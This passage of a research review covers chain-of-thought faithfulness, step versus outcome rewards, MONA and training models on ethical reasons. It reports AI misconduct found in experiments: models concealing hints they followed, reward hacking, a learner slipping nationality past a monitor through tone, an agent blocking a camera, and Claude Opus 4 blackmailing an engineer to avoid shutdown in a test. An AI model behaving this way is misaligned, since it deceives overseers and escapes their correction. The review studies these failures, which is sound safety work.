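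DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgment. When Young classified the same traces a second way, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Readers can therefore learn little about a model's faithfulness from a single percentage unless they know the hints and the judge. Still, both studies found that DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention a hint that had changed its answer, in about a quarter of cases in Young's test and three-fifths in Anthropic's.

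A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers.

### When a model has to write the steps down

A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it in the trace, because the hint already contains the answer. If using a hint takes a calculation that the model can't do internally, the model must do it in the trace, where a reader can see it. Emmons and colleagues found support for this argument in 2025, but they tested only Google's Gemini models.

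In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment in October 2026 with eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. The complex hint was a rule for calculating a wrong answer, such as $(X + D) \bmod 4$, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, starting with A as 0. Here $X$ is 23 and $D$ is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C.

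All eleven models followed simple hints to a wrong option more often than they would have picked it by chance. The share of answers that followed the hint without acknowledging it exceeded the chance rate by 3 percentage points in the most open models and by 38 points in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell to about zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always showed the calculation.

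The experiment can't show why models followed complex hints less often. They may have been unable to decode the hints without writing out their reasoning, or writing it out may have made them less willing to follow the hints. Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much models needed the trace by comparing the models' accuracy in decoding hints with and without it. This need varied between models; for example, most needed a trace to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. A safety argument based on this need would therefore have to be tested again for each new model.

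Models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. This is encouraging, but they could stop writing it out. Training a model on how its traces look can make the traces less informative while the behavior they were supposed to reveal continues.

Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo 3, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. After the stage in which it imitated example responses, the model followed simple hints 19% of the time and concealed this in 43% of those cases. It would often work out the right answer, notice that the hint gave a different one, and write that it would go with the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed hints only 15% of the time but concealed this in 57% of those cases, often by constructing an argument for the hinted answer. The final stage, which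 rewarded correct answers, reduced hint-following to 10% but did not significantly change the rate of concealment. In this one model, the traces were most open about hints right after imitation training, when the model was also easiest to mislead.

Hint tests are also limited because a model can mention a hint without being influenced by it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured a hint's influence by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and observing the effect on the answer. Across 30 traces, this measure had almost no correlation with whether the model acknowledged the hint. In the nine cases where the hint had changed the answer, the correlation was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

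Traces can also mislead readers about when a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing steps long after the answer is fixed. Those steps may be clear and correct without having contributed to the answer.

### What a reviewer gains from the process

A trace can help someone check an answer without fully explaining it. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, using code that AI agents had written. An agent's trajectory contains its messages, every command it ran and every result it received, so it is much more complete than most records of human processes.

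Three coding models each attempted 113 programming tasks, which produced 339 pieces of code. To get a list of known problems, Luo and colleagues had a language model compare each piece with a reference solution and write review comments, 882 in all. They had first tested this method on 100 code changes written by people, and it recovered 81% of the points that human reviewers had raised. Another model then reviewed the coding models' work without seeing the reference solutions. It used two review programs, so there were six combinations of coding model and review program.

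The reviewer found 23.0% of the known problems on average when it had only the final code change and the surrounding project, and 25.9% when it also had access to the full trajectory. Results improved in only four of the six combinations and got slightly worse in the other two, where the same model wrote and reviewed the code. The reviewer's requests for parts of the trajectory returned only about 10% of its text, so it may have missed much of what could have helped.

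Luo and colleagues then tried four ways to make the trajectory easier to use, and all of them did better than simply providing it. The simplest kept the messages and dropped the commands and their results. The most successful had the reviewer turn the trajectory into a map of questions before looking at the code. Each question referred to a particular event and proposed a test. The table compares these two with reviewing the code alone:

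| What the reviewer used | All known problems found | Problems that made the code fail its task | Typical cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code only | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Code and messages | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Code and map of questions | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

The large gain in the third column is based on only 51 problems. The map also did not replace an ordinary review. In one of the six combinations, the review that used the map found 58 problems that the review of the code alone missed, but it missed 28 that the code-only review found.

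The comparison could exaggerate the value of the process, because reviewers with the trajectory could read the original request in it, while reviewers with only the code received no description of the task. Some of the improvement may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. But nearly all the questions in the maps cited events other than the request, which suggests that the reviewers did use the rest of the trajectory. A fairer test would give every reviewer the request.

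An agent's description of its work can help a reviewer decide what to test, even when the description is false. In one case, an agent was extending a Python library that converts raw data into objects and lets programmers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote in a message that its new code would still use those functions. The reviewer tested this by registering a function that always returned 999. The old code returned 999 and the new code returned 1, so the new code was bypassing the function.

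This use demands less of a trace than relying on it to reveal why a model gave an answer, because the reviewer can check each claim against the code. But the study measured only how many known problems the reviewers found, not how many of their other comments were wrong. The reviewers were also models, so it is uncertain how much a person with limited time would gain from the same records.

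## Is it better to reward good steps or good results?

Developers can also use a reviewer's judgments to train the model that did the work. Unlike an imitator, a model trained this way writes its own steps, so it can discover methods that nobody demonstrated. Some of those methods may earn a high score without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Rewarding results alone has produced models that are very strong at mathematics. Judging the steps matters more when bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer, or when a good result is easy to fake.

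### How a model learns to grade

In one grade-school problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model that Uesato and colleagues trained gave the right answer, 12, but its solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". A reward based only on the final answer gives this solution the same score as one with correct reasoning.

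People can't grade every solution a model writes during training, so researchers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the grades. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labeled by their final answers. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. In Uesato and colleagues' version, both kinds make a prediction after every step and differ only in their labels. Suppose the third step of a four-step solution is wrong, and so is the final answer. The outcome labels mark all four steps as incorrect, while the process labels mark the first two as correct and the last two as incorrect. If a second error canceled the first, the outcome labels would mark all four steps as correct.

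To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step predictions together:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} P(\text{step } h \text{ is correct})$$

Ten steps that each have a 98% chance of being correct give a score of 0.82. If one step's chance drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25. The rule slightly favors short solutions, since twenty steps at 98% score 0.67.

### Two early comparisons

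In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the rewarded model and the imitator that nearly tied on final answers differed more in their reasoning. Among the problems each model got right, 19.8% of the rewarded model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. The human raters often disagreed, so the first figure could be from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%, depending on whether one rater or both had to find an error.

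A closer test of the two kinds of reward used models that had all started by imitating the same worked solutions. One then trained on solutions that an outcome reward model had picked, and another on steps that a process reward model had picked. During testing, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them:

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
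|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation only | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The last two rows are almost the same. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other settings bad behavior can improve the result, as when an assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

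Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems and far more labels. Workers labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first error in each. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model chose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model was right on 72.9% and the outcome reward model on 63.8%. Taking the most common answer was right on 61.3%.

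The two reward models had trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many, while the process labels concentrated on wrong solutions that earlier versions of the process reward model had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore also trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, labeled by the large process reward model instead of by people. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, probably because they show where a solution went wrong. When most attempts at a hard problem fail, another label that only marks an attempt as wrong adds little information. Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier near tie to Uesato and colleagues having fewer than 10,000 step labels.

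OpenAI used these scores to choose among a model's solutions. Training the model on them is a harder test, because the model can learn to produce whatever the reward model wrongly approves.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that owed much of its ability to rewards for right answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned without demonstrations of reasoning. Training rewarded it for correct answers, or for code that passed its tests, and separately for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it did more checking and tried more alternative approaches.

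For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training method then compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If all 16 solutions follow the format and four are correct, each correct one gets $A_i = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training makes every token of a solution more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. A faulty step in a correct solution is therefore reinforced as much as the good steps. Training can still work over many samples, because useful steps should appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

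DeepSeek used no reward models for reasoning tasks, whether for steps or for outcomes. It had found that models learned to exploit them in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward models to keep up took a lot of resources. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarizes an account of DeepSeek's failed experiments, it was also hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. DeepSeek also suspected that training on human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones.

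R1-Zero's traces were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This simple reward for the process made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance.

Later experiments support DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained models using only the scores from leading open process reward models. The models earned almost perfect scores but solved very few problems. One reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, while another encouraged very short text with too little content to be wrong. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models raised their scores by padding solutions with extra steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one model learned to write a single step and stop.

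### Rewarding rigor

A final-answer reward is little use for proofs, which usually have no number to check. In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems and score it. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0.

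Shao and colleagues trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, and at first rewarded it mainly for how closely its scores matched theirs. It could therefore earn reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the problems it listed. To prevent this, they added a second verifier that checks whether the listed problems are real. The average quality of the first verifier's reports, as measured by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

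The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the model gives itself, and $m$ the quality of its self-assessment. If the response follows the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

A model that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 by accurately reporting the proof's flaws, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, the reward can reach 0.62 if the model assesses it accurately, but at most 0.50 if the model claims it is perfect.

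Using a great deal of computation during the test, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded its proofs. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable model with a different reward, so we can't tell from the score how much the reward contributed. Their method falls between process and outcome supervision. It gives one score at the end, but because the result being scored is the proof itself, the score depends on whether every step is valid.

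Direct comparisons of the two kinds of reward have continued on small models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on grade-school problems and kept everything but the reward fixed. One version earned a reward for a right final answer, another for the share of its steps that were correct, and three more for mixtures of the two. The table gives the share of 1,319 test problems each version answered correctly and the share of its traces that were logically sound on a sample of 45:

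| Reward | Correct answers | Sound traces |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |

Step rewards led to many more right answers. According to the paper's abstract, they also led to more valid reasoning, but the detailed results show the opposite for the version trained on step rewards alone. That version wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have fixed much of this, though with 45 problems the difference between 22% and 60% is only 17 traces. A reward weighted 90% toward answers scored 49.3%, worse than rewarding answers alone, and Palandye and colleagues can only suggest that the two signals conflicted.

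The step reward also came close to imitation. A program counted a step as correct if it matched a calculation in a human-written solution. The model trained on step rewards therefore received information from those solutions that the other model lacked, which may explain some of its ten-point lead.

Results from other tasks also favor giving the steps some weight. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on answers alone made models worse than before at abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation from observations). A 20% weight on matching the expected trace prevented this. In *FaithMed* (2026), medical reasoning improved most when individual steps earned rewards. Data-analysis agents in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) stopped improving after 200 training steps when rewarded only for results, but continued to improve when also rewarded for their process.

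According to *VeriGate* (2026), a program that checks answers is reliable but gives little information about each attempt, while a process reward model gives more information but makes mistakes that a solver can exploit. Because of this tradeoff, many researchers now try to combine the two. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, trains a process reward model on a few step labels and many final-answer labels.

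### How much information is in a final score?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes need not take much more data than learning from step rewards. In its model, each action $a_h$ in a situation $s_h$ earns a reward, and the total reward $R$ for a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its $H$ steps. The learner gets the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total for each of the same trajectories under outcome supervision.

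The learner can often work backwards from the totals. Suppose a task involves choosing A or B and then C or D, and each choice adds a fixed amount to the total. The recorded totals are 0.5 for A then D, 0.5 for B then C, and 0.1 for B then D. Replacing B with A adds 0.4, and so does replacing D with C. A then C must therefore total 0.9, even though nobody has tried it.

Jia and colleagues do this in general by choosing the step rewards that best fit the recorded totals:

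$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{records}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\right)^2$$

The learner can then use these estimates with any method designed for step rewards. If the true reward function is one of $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidates and there are $n$ records, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in a policy's estimated total is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

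$C$ measures how well the records cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some situation and how often the records contain that action in that situation. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, earlier choices don't affect later situations, and the records contain random choices. A policy that always takes the first option has $C = 2$. If the records had to cover entire sequences, the figure would be $2^{20}$, or about a million. The proof's main advance is showing that covering single steps is enough.

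Despite this result, process and outcome supervision could differ greatly in practice. For a fixed accuracy, the bound on the number of records grows with the cube of the task's length, so a task with ten times as many steps could need 1,000 times as many records. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, which by the last step identifies almost the whole trajectory, so $C$ can be enormous. A large $C$ weakens the guarantees for both kinds of supervision, so the comparison between them still holds, but both guarantees may be of little use.

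The theorem also assumes that the records already include good actions. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. When all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which was closest. Step rewards could help by distinguishing a good start from a bad one.

None of this contradicts the proofs that an imitator can need far fewer examples if it sees the steps. Those proofs compare against a learner that sees only the expert's answers, whereas a learner with outcome rewards sees every step of the trajectories and lacks only the grades for the steps. The reward theorem also assumes that the goal is to maximize total reward. If the reward counts only final answers, the nonsense about "2 days in a day" doesn't lower it, and no amount of outcome data will teach the model to avoid such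 nonsense.

Jia and colleagues also analyze a common way of producing step rewards without human labels. A program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, and counts the right answers. If a new step raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, the step earns 0.3. They prove that this change in the success rate, called the advantage, can serve as an ideal step reward, while rewarding the success rate itself can lead to worse policies. All the information in these step rewards comes from outcomes, which matters for the safety argument.

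### The safety argument for judging steps

Ought gave two reasons in 2022 for supervising an AI system's process rather than its outcomes. People could then use AI for tasks whose results take years to appear, and the system would have no outcome measure to game. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though they had not launched many similar telescopes. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason on questions such as the long-term effects of a policy, where results come too slowly. An AI business adviser trained on outcomes would learn to recommend whatever decisions led to high returns. Training on process would instead teach it to recommend decisions that a well-informed supervisor approved in advance.

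Ought also foresaw the pressure to reward results instead. Training an entire system on a single measure almost always improves its performance on that measure, but the parts of the system then lose their separate, understandable roles. DeepSeek's success with final-answer rewards fits this prediction.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made a similar case for "process-oriented learning", which it compared to practice with an expert coach. Anthropic expected people to understand a system's steps, because the system would have to justify them to earn approval. It also expected that a system would not be rewarded for succeeding by incomprehensible or harmful means, and that reviewers would mark down steps toward deception or the accumulation of resources. Anthropic thought this approach might be the most promising route to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. It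 wanted to learn when mixing in outcome rewards would cause problems, a question that is more pressing now that researchers favor combining the two kinds of reward.

These benefits depend on whether later rewards count toward earlier steps. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant that learns from its users' total satisfaction over many conversations could raise that total by nudging people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action as it happens, and later ratings don't count toward earlier actions, the assistant gains nothing from changing their preferences. The second condition matters because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, even when every step has its own reward.

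### Rewarding foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this condition into a training method at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary learner chooses each action to increase the sum of its current and future rewards. A MONA learner chooses it to increase only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

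Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 1 point, whether they are thorough or trivial. The program would earn 0.6 points on thorough tests and 1 point on trivial ones. An ordinary learner would write trivial tests because its total would be 2 points instead of 1.6. A MONA learner gets no extra reward for choosing trivial tests, because the program's points don't count toward that choice. If the overseer values thoroughness, the MONA learner will write thorough tests.

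Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. A language model rewarded Gemini's tests for being valid and correct but ignored how much they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so its programs scored well on those tests but failed on a separate set of good ones. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs. Both versions used the same rules for giving rewards and differed only in how far back training applied each reward to earlier steps.

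The second experiment tested whether a model would hide information. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that the "right" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner stopped triggering the monitor but passed nationality on through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's as a cause for concern. The MONA learner did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

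In the third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An ordinary learner blocked the camera with one box so it could collect the reward twice. The MONA learner pushed in one box and finished.

The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision on it. The learner again encoded nationality in the tone, because this led the copy to the "right" decision. Step rewards calculated from success rates have the same weakness. They can be excellent for teaching mathematics, but they can also reward a step for consequences that no overseer would approve.

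MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. A model could earn full reward in one step by writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

### What the overseer can't see

Byrnes examines an earlier version of the idea, which he attributes to the writer Holden Karnofsky, and accepts that it solves a narrow problem. If training never rewards a step for its real-world consequences, it can't reinforce an attempt to gain power that brings benefits later. But he expects such a system to learn to write persuasive explanations for its auditors, and eventually misleading ones. Karnofsky replied that making a step look better than it is does not lead to an out-of-control AI, and Byrnes tentatively agrees.

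He thinks a more serious problem remains. Auditors care about consequences, so a system that wants approval benefits from predicting them, and it may come to want some of those consequences for their own sake. During training, this system would make the same proposals as one that wants only approval, so training would reinforce both. In a situation unlike any in training, the two could behave very differently, and the first might take an irreversible action before anyone could correct it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes an incentive for bad plans but doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue them for other reasons.

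Byrnes also objects that the method would make a very capable system much less useful. He imagines that an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from thousands of equally plausible ones. The auditor might have to redo much of the work to pick it out. Because the system optimizes only for approval, nothing else would lead it to ask the useful question.

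Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, and an overseer can put far more effort into a judgment during training than would be practical once the system is in use, for example by commissioning a research project. They also suggest that the system can explain its proposals, although they acknowledge that this gives it more opportunity to mislead. Another option is to count rewards over a few steps instead of one. In the box experiment, looking further ahead helped the agent succeed when the overseer's judgments were unreliable, but looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick.

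Both sides agree that rewarding steps would lose some good strategies. Both cite move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, but they later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that winning at Go is a perfectly defined goal. When the reward may be wrong, a successful strategy that nobody understands could be brilliant or could be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

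The MONA paper advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and monitoring would probably catch it. Byrnes thought that rewarding good steps instead of good results might not reduce the capability of 2023 systems, and might even increase it. He expected the loss to become severe once AI could work out things its supervisors had not. The MONA experiments can't show how severe, because in all three the researchers knew beforehand what a good plan looked like.

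## Do models learn good conduct better from reasons than from good answers?

Developers can teach a model how to behave by training it on acceptable replies alone, or on replies together with the deliberation that leads to them. If an AI agent declines to blackmail an engineer, the refusal alone doesn't show whether the agent has learned that blackmail is wrong or only that it should avoid situations that look like this one. Adding reasons to the training often improves behavior in situations unlike those in training. But most studies changed other things along with the reasons, and one large experiment got broad improvements by rewarding good answers.

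### What bad answers imply about their author

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and replies. The replies contained code with security holes that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

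Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when users had given a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains why an assistant without bad intent would write insecure code.

An artifact is evidence about its author. Suppose 1% of assistants are malicious, malicious ones leave a security hole in 90% of their programs, and well-meaning ones do so by accident in 5%. After one insecure program, the probability that the assistant is malicious is 15%, and after three it is 98%. If the user asks for a security hole, both kinds of assistant supply one, and the probability stays at 1%. Training doesn't carry out this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.

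*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it tested. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice reduced alignment slightly more than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because it looks more like an attempt to mislead.

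The legitimate request protected models less than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed this effect, at 0.3%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also brought back some misalignment by telling the model that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class.

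Training on good answers can hide a problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of ordinary questions, but to 43% when it was asked to answer in a code template. A model can therefore behave well in conversations that resemble its good training examples and still behave badly elsewhere.

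### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In one fictional test scenario, Claude works as an email agent and discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

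Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a longer account of the repair, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*. They used Claude to write thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, each offering an AI an unethical way to reach its goal. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 replies in which the AI declined. For a second version, they sampled replies under a hidden instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. These replies also declined, but they contained more reasoning about values. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behavior on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

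| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because in that data the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defenses should have more freedom to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up approvals and recommends that operations staff and executives decide together.

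Claude, rather than a person, wrote this deliberation. It drafted each reply under an instruction to follow its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have, then reviewed the reply against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. The training data therefore show a process that people endorse but were not recorded following, so an argument that close imitators of people are safe would not directly apply to a model trained on that data.

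It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they limited the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But besides asking for reasons, the most effective version of the hidden instruction told Claude to oppose deception, act transparently and leave final decisions to humans, which could change what the replies proposed as well as how they justified it. The plain refusals also contained some reasons. In one, Claude rejected sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". A cleaner test would delete the deliberation from the better replies and keep the actions the same.

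The advice data raise a similar doubt. A model trained on the drafts, without Claude's final rewrite, had a misalignment rate of 19%, close to the 22% of the model with no additional training. The drafts were advice about ethical problems, so they presumably contained reasons too. If so, giving reasons was not enough, and the quality of the replies accounted for most of the improvement.

On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice behaved better than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Training on such scenarios showed the same limitation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, their results are weaker evidence of good values because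 both had trained on scenarios similar to the test.

Anthropic draws four lessons from this work. Training a model on situations close to a test can raise its score without improving its conduct elsewhere. Training on principles can carry over to very different situations. Demonstrations of good behavior are often not enough on their own, and they work best when combined with explanations and a fuller description of Claude's character. The quality and variety of the data also matter a great deal.

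In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories narrate a character's thoughts as well as its actions, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. In another experiment, they added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Misalignment then fell faster, although the additions did not involve giving reasons.

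### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI had already trained models on explicit reasoning about safety, as *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes. It began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each request, OpenAI added the relevant part of its safety policy to the instructions, and the model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. OpenAI then removed the policy from the instructions but kept the trace, which referred to it. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the examples. OpenAI trained the model to imitate the remaining traces and answers, so it had to recall the policy without having it in the instructions. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

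In one example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code and asks for a payment method that the police can't track. In its trace, the model decodes the message, recognizes the trick and applies the policy on illegal activity. It then refuses. People wrote the policy but did not write the traces or answers by hand.

The resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But the two models also differed in general reasoning ability, so the comparison can't show what the policy-based traces contributed.

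Working with the evaluation group Apollo Research, OpenAI later taught o3 and o4-mini to reason from a short set of rules against deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments that other researchers had built separately from the training tasks, so this is good evidence that the training carried over to new situations. A few serious failures remained. In conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. Neither comparison included a model trained on the same good answers without the reasoning.

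The results also depend on which model writes the reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, paired seven teacher models with six smaller or less capable students. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students were not reliably safer. When a 14-billion-parameter student learned from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its performance on general tests fell by about half. Studies that compare training on reasons with training on answers therefore need to use the same teacher for both.

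A written policy can also contain conflicting principles. Anthropic found that the training signal then becomes mixed and that models resolve the conflict in different ways.

### Keeping the answers the same

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same answers but different explanations. They first trained each copy on documents about an AI's values. In one set, the AI preferred certain cheeses because they were affordable, and in the other because they were American. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability explanation preferred affordable art, clothes and transport, and the other gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture.

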